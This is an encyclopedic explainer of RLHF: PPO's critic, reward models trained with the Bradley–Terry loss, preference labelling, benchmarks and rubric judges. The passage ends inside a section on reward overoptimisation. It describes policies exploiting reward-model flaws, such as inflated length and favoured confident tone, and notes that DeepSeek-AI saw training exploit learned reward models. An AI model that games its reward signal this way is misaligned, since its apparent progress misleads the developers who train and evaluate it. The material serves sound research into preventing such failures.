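# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the critic in PPO training of language models

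## The models and quantities in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system for tasks where nobody can write a formula for success but people can tell a better attempt from a worse one. Developers use it mainly on language models, which are neural networks that read a text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. The classic version uses an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this last step. PPO adds another learned network, the critic, which predicts the finished answer's score from a partial answer.

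### The training pipeline

A language model that has only been pretrained to predict large amounts of internet text continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares how two models respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, supplies the right name and then continues with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which was also trained with RLHF and related methods, answers in two sentences.

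The standard RLHF recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI's GPT-3 was turned into a family of models called InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate good responses written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine sampled responses to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and overall there were roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. A *preference label* is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better.

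The *reward model* learns from those labels to score the preferred response higher than the other one. It is a language model with a different last layer, so it takes a prompt and a finished response and outputs a single number, the score, instead of token probabilities.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage, and it needs prompts but no further labels. Each InstructGPT model wrote 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons on the new model's answers and retraining the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, so during PPO the reward model scored text from a different model than those that had produced most of its training data.

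### Four networks, two of them learning

The PPO stage uses four networks. The *policy* is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. Each response it samples during training is called a *rollout*. The *reference model* is a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, used to measure how far the policy has drifted. PPO updates the policy and the critic (often called the value model or value function), while the reference model and the reward model stay frozen.

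The policy, reward model and critic can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a critic of 6 billion parameters with every policy they trained, including one of 175 billion. Two years earlier, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had made all three models the same size. They also gave the critic separate parameters, because in a shared network the critic's updates could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training. A critic as large as the policy roughly doubles the memory used in training, as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and much of the later argument about critics starts from this extra memory use.

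### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and collects rewards. For a language model, the state $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ is the *prefix*, meaning the prompt $x$ plus the response so far. The action is the next token, $y_t$. The next state is always the old prefix with that token added, so the transition involves no randomness. The reward model's score arrives only when the policy emits the token that ends its response, so a 500-token response earns one score, at token 500.

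Lambert notes that many implementations therefore treat the whole response as a single action. This describes the reward well, but the critic would then do little more than predict a score from the prompt. The critic is more useful when each token is treated as a separate action.

In that view the *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the response:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

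Elsewhere in reinforcement learning a discount factor usually shrinks rewards that lie further off. RLHF normally leaves it out, so a reward at the end counts in full at every earlier token. The *value* of a prefix is the average return the current policy would collect if it continued from that prefix many times over:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t\,\right]$$

The *advantage* of a token is how much better things stand after it than the policy's average from that prefix:

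$$A^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) = r_t + V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

Suppose a response to an arithmetic problem earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the policy reaches the right answer 60% of the time from some prefix, the value there is 0.6. A next token that commits it to a sound method and raises the success rate to 90% has an advantage of +0.3. A mistaken token that cuts the rate to 10% has an advantage of −0.5. When the advantages are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt alone. For a right answer, this sum is small if the policy usually gets the question right, and 0.95 if it gets it right one time in twenty.

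The superscript $\pi$ in these formulas indicates that value depends on both the prefix and the policy. A stronger policy can succeed from a prefix where a weaker one would usually fail.

Computing these values exactly would mean averaging over every possible continuation, which is infeasible for a real language model, so the critic $V_\phi$ approximates them. In the simplest version, it is trained to minimise the squared error $(V_\phi(s_t) - R)^2$, where $R$ is the total reward the rollout went on to receive. A single pass over a rollout gives a prediction at every token. PPO then uses generalized advantage estimation to combine these predictions with the observed rewards into an estimated advantage for each token.

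### The objective and the KL penalty

The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the collection of prompts, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over responses the policy samples, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the policy puts weight on text that the reference model finds unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price.

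Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, explained that the penalty keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In some of their experiments the penalty was also part of the task, because labellers judged only the style of a continuation and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on standard language benchmarks, so for their main InstructGPT models they added a term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well.

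The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so PPO implementations can apply the KL penalty token by token. With the $\beta$ of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, a token to which the policy gives probability 0.5 and the reference model 0.1 receives a penalty of $0.02 \times \ln 5$, or about 0.03. The reward model's score at the end of the response is then not the only reward, and the critic's target is that score minus the KL penalties on the rest of the response.

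### The reward model and the critic compared

The reward model and the critic are easy to confuse because both are language models that output numbers. InstructGPT's critic also started training as a copy of its reward model.

| | Reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt and finished response | Prefix: prompt and response so far |
| Training labels | Human comparisons | Rewards observed on the policy's rollouts |
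| Target | Fixed during the PPO stage | Moves as the policy changes |
| Use | Sets the goal | Reduces noise in the policy update and assigns credit to tokens |

A score of 0.7 is good on a hard prompt but poor on an easy one, and an update that ignores this difference will reward mediocre answers to easy prompts. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the score corrects for the difference. A prediction used this way is called a *baseline*. The critic's predictions also change from token to token, so they can indicate where a response went right or wrong, which is what "assigning credit" in the last row means.

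Errors in the reward model and the critic have different effects. If the reward model overrates long answers, PPO will train the policy to write long answers, and an excellent critic will only speed this up. A bad critic doesn't change the objective, but it makes the policy updates noisier or makes them adjust the probabilities of the wrong tokens.

Reward models and critics are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Some researchers train *outcome reward models*, which predict at every token whether a solution will end in a correct answer, and this prediction closely resembles a value. Lambert distinguishes the two by the source of their labels. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of solutions already marked right or wrong, while a critic learns from the current policy's rollouts. People sometimes also use "critic" for models that generate text critiquing an answer or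 stating which of two answers is better, but these are a different kind of model.

### Verifiable rewards

Much of the recent evidence about critics comes from training runs without human feedback. On tasks where a program can check the result, the outcome of the check, called a *verifiable reward*, can replace the reward model's score. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a rule gives 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a compiler runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they were hard to check automatically. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, having seen large-scale training exploit their flaws, but still used them to train for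 helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check.

PPO works the same way whether the reward comes from a reward model or from checking the answer. When the reward is 1 or 0, the value is the probability that the policy will finish correctly from this prefix. Results on mathematics may not carry over to human feedback, however. A reward model's score is learned and has errors of its own, which a critic in RLHF also has to predict. Response lengths differ too. Ouyang and colleagues capped responses at about 1,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-AI allowed 32,768 and later 65,536. DeepSeek-AI did not use a critic, but if it had, many more tokens would have separated an early prediction from the reward. Lambert reports that many reasoning runs also switch off the KL penalty, which removes the per-token penalties from the critic's target.

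### A short history

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) established the modern form of the method on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. Their labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the Atari agents were already trained with a critic. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, using PPO. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to change its style, but with 60,000 comparisons on summarisation it learned mostly to copy whole sentences. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers more closely, used larger models, and in 2020 obtained summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the human-written ones. InstructGPT followed in 2022, and then ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained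 by the same methods with slight changes in data collection. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 drew attention to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes less compute because it has no critic and instead compares each response with the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. Training with GRPO raised an early version of the model from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition, and critic-free training spread quickly in work on reasoning. Researchers have since returned to the critic. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) lists eight papers from 2025 and 2026 that rework critic-based training, and *Start Classifying* (2026) changes how the critic represents its predictions. In November 2026 *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO over more than 1,200 training runs and concluded that neither is better in every setting.

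## How a reward model is built from human preference labels

### Collecting the comparisons

A developer first needs prompts like the ones the finished model will receive. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers who had tried early InstructGPT models in OpenAI's web interface. They kept at most 200 prompts per customer and never put the same customer's prompts in both the training and the test data. Of the prompts, 46% asked the model to write something, such as a short story, and 12% were open questions. One or more models then generate several answers to each prompt, and people compare the answers.

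The labellers work from written instructions, which varied widely between the early projects. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys a Reddit post to somebody who can read only the summary. They trained their labellers and gave them regular feedback. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to work out what the user wanted, and to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm. They reversed that priority for the final evaluation, so the reward model had learned a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge the result. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, left more to the labellers. Their crowdworkers held open conversations with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one using their own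 judgment. In separate conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

People could instead give each answer a mark out of seven. But labellers mark to different standards, and a labeller's own standard may drift over a week of work. To compare two answers, a labeller only has to decide which is better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used comparisons in *Skywork-Reward-V2* because it was impractical to hold all their labellers, both people and language models, to one marking standard, even though marking answers singly had worked better elsewhere. But a comparison label doesn't show whether either answer is good, and a slight preference counts as much as an obvious one. Bai and colleagues recorded how strongly each crowdworker felt, but used this only to discard the weakest preferences.

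Labellers can also rank several answers at once, as they did for InstructGPT. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs overlap heavily. If one of nine answers is terrible, eight of the 36 pairs record that. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each answer took part in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting its training pairs too closely and doing worse on new ones. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch. The network then scores each answer once, and the loss is the average over the prompt's pairs. Averaging also stops a nine-answer prompt from counting six times as much as a four-answer one.

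### From choices to scores

The labels are choices, but PPO needs numbers. A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two, and Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, derives the training loss from it. Each response has a positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers response $w$ to response $l$ with probability $p_w/(p_w+p_l)$. A response twice as strong as its rival therefore wins two times out of three. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, gives

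$$P(w \succ l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward model $r_\theta$ supplies the scores, and training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising, on average over the labelled pairs,

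$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the other 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$.

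The derivative of the loss is $-(1-0.69) = -0.31$ with respect to the preferred score and $+0.31$ with respect to the other. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pushes the preferred score up and the other one down with equal force. The size of the push is the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller did not make. When the model already has the pair in the right order with a gap of 4, the push is only 0.02. With the same gap in the wrong order it is 0.98, so badly misjudged pairs dominate the training. (Both scores come from one network, so an actual update also shifts the scores of other responses.)

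People often disagree about which response in a pair is better. If 70% of labels favour one response, training settles at a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, where the predicted probability is also 70%. The score gap therefore predicts how labellers would split. Chess ratings use the same arithmetic, and Bai and colleagues converted one point of score into about 174 Elo points. When every label on a pair agrees, the scores keep moving apart for as long as training continues, because no finite gap gives a predicted probability of 100%. According to Lambert, most developers make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a second pass sometimes helps in *RewardBench 2*, where eight of the eighteen best reward models they trained used two passes.

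The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. The labels only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the scores on cookery prompts and subtracting 3 from those on legal prompts would also leave the loss unchanged. Developers fix the overall level after training. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries. Neither shift fixes the level for individual prompts, which is one more reason for PPO to subtract a baseline.

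### The network

A language model's hidden state is its internal summary of the text at each position. In an ordinary language model, the last layer turns the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, whereas the new layer in a reward model turns it into a single number. Stiennon and colleagues started with their supervised summarisation model and gave the new layer random starting values. If the hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, the new layer has only about four thousand parameters, so nearly everything the reward model can detect in a text comes from the language model underneath.

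Developers normally read the score at the last token of the response. These language models process text from left to right, so only the last position has access to the whole response.

A reward model's quality depends heavily on its base model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on several base models and found that those built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than reward models ten times larger built on Llama and Tülu. Ouyang and colleagues kept their reward model at 6 billion parameters, partly to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a starting point for the critic.

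### Labeller agreement and early accuracy

The three early projects differed widely in how often people agreed. Chance agreement on a pair is 50%.

| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summaries of Reddit posts | Following instructions | Open conversation |
| Labels | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings on 33,000 prompts | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, 44,000 for harm |
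| Reward model parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 6 billion | 13 million to 52 billion |
| Agreement | Labeller with researcher 77%; researcher with researcher 73% | Labeller with labeller 73% | Crowdworker with researcher 63% |

Bai and colleagues chose their crowdworkers for how well they wrote and did not filter them by agreement, which may explain the low figure. Stiennon and colleagues had the narrowest task and supervised their labellers closely.

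Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns more than the preferences of particular labellers by splitting them into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose comparisons they had trained on. No model could have scored 100%, because the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The highest possible score, reached by always predicting the majority choice, depends on how the disagreement was spread across pairs. It would be about 73% if about half of the pairs were toss-ups and everyone agreed on the rest, and about 84% if every pair were equally contentious.

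Bai and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both the number of comparisons and the size of the model, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the data or parameters.

### Larger preference sets and labels from AI

By 2025, public preference data included tens of millions of pairs, many of them labelled by language models. AI labels date back at least to *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used human labels for helpfulness and AI feedback for harmlessness. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI collected 40 million pairs from public sources and tested how many were useful.

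In the first stage, human annotators produced "gold" labels by checking a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines for factual claims and running code. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, looked for gold pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A group of language models labelled the new pairs, with comparable gold examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, which used no human annotators, the best reward model so far checked the remaining pairs, and the language models relabelled those where its ranking differed from the existing label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. The final training set held 26 million pairs.

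Adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the starting model. With curated data, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a test on the first round alone, human curation raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering the data with language models raised it by 0.1. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for labels from annotators who followed the full protocol and used its tools. AI labels made the large dataset feasible, but they helped little without human labels to guide them.

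### Benchmarks and current scores

The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of prompts with one better and one worse answer, and a reward model gets a point when it scores the better one higher. It soon became a poor guide to reward model quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or very similar training data, and that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve scores on other benchmarks.

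Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2 in June 2025. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased queries from real users, and covers factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. Outside the ties category, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The ties category has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

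*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) compared several kinds of judge on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore differences in style, and JudgeBench, which tests whether it can identify the correct answer.

| Judge | How it judges | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | One score per answer | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
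| RM-R1 (32B) | Reasons in text, then picks | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| RRM (32B) | Reasons in text, then picks | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Auto-Rubric (32B) | Written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | General model, prompted | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM (27B) | Written criteria and tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

An 8-billion-parameter model from July 2025, trained only with the Bradley–Terry loss, was still within a point of the top RewardBench 2 score in this table. An experimental version, trained on the 26 million pairs plus some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, had scored 86.5. Later measurements are consistent with this. In October 2026, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reported 87.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on the portion of RewardBench 2 it used, against 73.2% for the general model Qwen3-32B. In September 2026, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reported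 75% for OpenAI's GPT-6, but on only 100 prompts, with a margin of error of eight or nine points.

The ranking changes on other tests. IF-RewardBench measures how well a judge ranks answers by how fully they follow instructions, where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference order and 0 means none. Chen and colleagues report scores of 0.13 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.51 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. RRM and RM-R1 scored even lower than the Skywork model, so reasoning in text did not fix this weakness.

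A reward model's benchmark score also predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes many answers and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and several of the highest-scoring ones often failed to improve the policy at all. The researchers traced these failures to reward models that came from a different line of base models than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. They therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model and train it within their own setup, instead of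 downloading the finished model.

### Reward models that reason in text

A *generative reward model* keeps the ordinary output layer of a language model and writes its judgement as text, usually some reasoning followed by a verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes these trained judges from "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a developer prompts a general model to compare two answers, and from *scalar* reward models, which give one score per answer. Generative reward models are appealing because they can work through a calculation or check a claim before deciding.

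PPO still needs a number for each response, but the judge outputs text. A common solution is to use the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict token. *RRC* (2026) compares a scalar and a generative reward model, both trained from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same labels. The generative model was much better at ranking answers, but using its scores for reinforcement learning brought only a marginal improvement. One reason is that a judge's verdict probabilities tend to move close to 0 or 1 after it writes out its reasoning. A narrow win and an overwhelming one then earn nearly the same reward, so the reward loses the information about margin that a Bradley–Terry gap carries.

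Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a bigger discrepancy in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories ordered by readers' votes and used its preferences as the standard. They then trained smaller judges to predict those preferences, some by reasoning first and others by answering immediately. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. They then used each judge to train policies with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of newly generated responses and has no critic. The immediate-answer judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the best policy reached 961 Elo points with the immediate-answer judge and 803 with the reasoning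 judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge later fell to 501.

This result is tentative because the judge that set the standard also answered immediately, so it may have shared the quick judges' preferences, and because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods. A smaller follow-up with another standard was inconclusive. Still, as in the PPO results of Malik and colleagues, accuracy on a fixed set of answers didn't determine how good the trained policy would be.

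A judge's written reasoning can also mislead, because it need not support the verdict (*Judging the Justification*, 2026). A judge can assess only the text it is given. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes training against a judge that was not given the policy's hidden reasoning. The length of that reasoning drifted, and an attempt to hold it to a target still shortened it by 60% and lowered the score on a mathematics competition by more than 25 points.

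### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. For a product description, it might require fewer than 200 words, a mention of the price and no invented features. A judge assesses the response on each criterion $c_m$ separately, giving results $s_1, \dots, s_M$, and a fixed rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines them:

$$r(x, y) = \mathcal{A}(s_1, \dots, s_M)$$

The rule might be a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, or it might give zero whenever a safety criterion fails. An explicit rule makes the standard visible and lets developers change it without collecting new labels. Someone still has to write the criteria and choose the weights, which a Bradley–Terry model would have learned from the comparisons.

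Chen and colleagues gave a judge a library of rubrics, reference answers, checklists and tools, along with a procedure for choosing among them and recording evidence for each criterion. With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, this raised the average score on the three benchmarks in the table from 83.9 to 86.2. Pasting the same kind of material into the prompt lowered it to 81.0, so the procedure accounted for the gain. Rubrics don't guarantee quality either, since OpenRubrics, an 8-billion-parameter rubric model, scored only 67.3 on RewardBench 2.

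Skill-RM had a small advantage as a training reward. Policies trained with it averaged 45.9 on three instruction-following tests, against 44.7 for VerIF, the most comparable alternative. The judge also takes several steps to evaluate each response, while a scalar model needs one pass, and a PPO run may require hundreds of thousands of judgements.

### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response to a prompt a single score for all labellers. Suppose 60% of labellers always prefer detailed answers and 40% always prefer short ones. The best-fitting reward for a detailed answer is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than for a short one. This difference correctly predicts the 60–40 split, but PPO will then train the policy to give everyone detailed answers.

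Within one group of labellers, a shared scale seems a fair approximation. The InstructGPT reward models lost less than three points of accuracy when predicting new labellers' choices, though all of those labellers had passed the same screening test. A shared scale works less well across different goals. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people found harmless, and the reverse also held. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially in larger models. Newer judges still have the problem. *VERA* (2026) reports that adapting an 8-billion-parameter judge to chat preferences cut its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 81% to 50%. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), reweighting the judge Kimi-K3 raised its accuracy from 60.5% to 75.2% on one preference dataset but only from 69.0% to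 69.3% on another, which suggests that different groups of labels reflect preferences for different qualities. Rubrics are one way to address this, because developers can keep the criteria separate and weight them differently for different uses.

Another assumption is that preferences are consistent. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, the score gaps add up to 1.6, so A must beat C 83% of the time. No set of scores can represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The InstructGPT data could not have revealed such circles within one labeller's judgements, because a person who ranks nine answers in a single order cannot express one. AI judges can be inconsistent even on a single pair, and *JudgePanel* (2026) found that most specialised judges were swayed by which answer came first. To deal with this, Raychev and colleagues had the judge compare each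 pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. A *pairwise* reward model, which reads both responses together and outputs the probability that one is better, can represent a circle, but it does not give each response a score of its own. Chen and colleagues describe a corresponding training objective, in which the policy maximises its chance of beating responses from a reference policy.

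Finally, the model assumes that labelling noise depends only on the score gap, so two pairs with the same gap should produce the same share of surprising labels. Bai and colleagues checked this by grouping pairs by gap and comparing predicted with actual agreement. The match was very close for reward models trained on helpfulness alone, while the predictions of those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly too cautious. But an average over many pairs can hide errors on particular kinds of answer. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, their reward model was confidently wrong in three cases, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers had not expected the crowdworkers to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. More labels of the same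 kind would repeat this mistake, because the labellers share it.

Some developers have changed the loss to use more of what labellers report. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap, so that a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other by more. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. The *Plackett–Luce* model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining answer, but it still places all answers on a single scale. When Liu and colleagues compared reward models built on Gemma 2 27B, every version with a modified loss had a lower average score than their earlier model. Their gains came from better labels, which they got by letting annotators look things up.

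## How a reward model trained on limited labels fails under optimisation

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers. During PPO, the policy generates the answers, and every update makes the high-scoring ones more common. Over many updates, the policy moves away from the text that labellers judged and towards text that the reward model overrates.

Suppose labellers compared answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer one usually won because it explained more. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. PPO then makes longer answers more likely, and the score keeps rising even when the policy writes 900 words, a length no labeller has judged. This is *overoptimisation*, which means training past the point where a higher score still means a better response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length to illustrate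 this failure, and reports that some optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

Optimisation amplifies a reward model's overestimates more than its underestimates. When the model overrates a bad answer, the policy writes more answers like it, whereas when the model underrates a good one, the policy writes fewer and the error stops mattering much. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so an error of $\Delta r$ in the score gap between two responses multiplies their relative odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). With a $\beta$ of 0.1, overrating a response by 0.3 makes it about 20 times as common, relative to its rivals, as it should be. Actual runs usually stop short of this optimum, but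 they move towards it. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore treats reward modelling as a prediction problem in which errors on high-scoring responses carry exponentially more weight, whereas an ordinary accuracy test counts every labelled pair equally.

### Three sources of error

With too few comparisons, a reward model picks up accidents of the sample. Gao and colleagues describe errors of this sort as random noise added to the true quality. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, a response that scores $s$ above average has an expected true quality above average of

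$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real. The policy still improves, though by less than its score suggests, so this kind of noise cannot explain why policies eventually get worse.

The labels may also be wrong. Random mistakes do limited harm. If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B and labellers record the wrong choice 20% of the time, A still wins 74% of the comparisons. The gap between their reward scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but A still scores higher. A bias that labellers share does not average out. If a confident tone impresses most of them, the reward model learns to score that tone highly, and further labels reinforce the error.

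The remaining source of error is that training the policy changes its responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, defines a *reward-model generalisation gap* as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured part of this gap before reinforcement learning began. They treated an existing reward model's preferences as correct and trained other reward models to imitate it. One trained only on other models' responses ranked 76% of pairs of those responses correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy they were about to train. A reward model trained only on that policy's responses ranked 66% of the policy's pairs correctly, so unfamiliar text explains about 7 of the 17 points.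 The rest probably reflects harder comparisons, since two answers from one model tend to be similar.

More labels of the same kind reduce sampling error, average out random mistakes, and may help a reward model generalise a little further. But another million comparisons of 50-to-300-word answers would still include no judgements of 900-word answers.

### The gold-model experiment

Tracking overoptimisation with human judges is expensive, because researchers need fresh judgements at many points in every run. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the *gold* model. Its scores determined which response was labelled as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train *proxy* reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter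 policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

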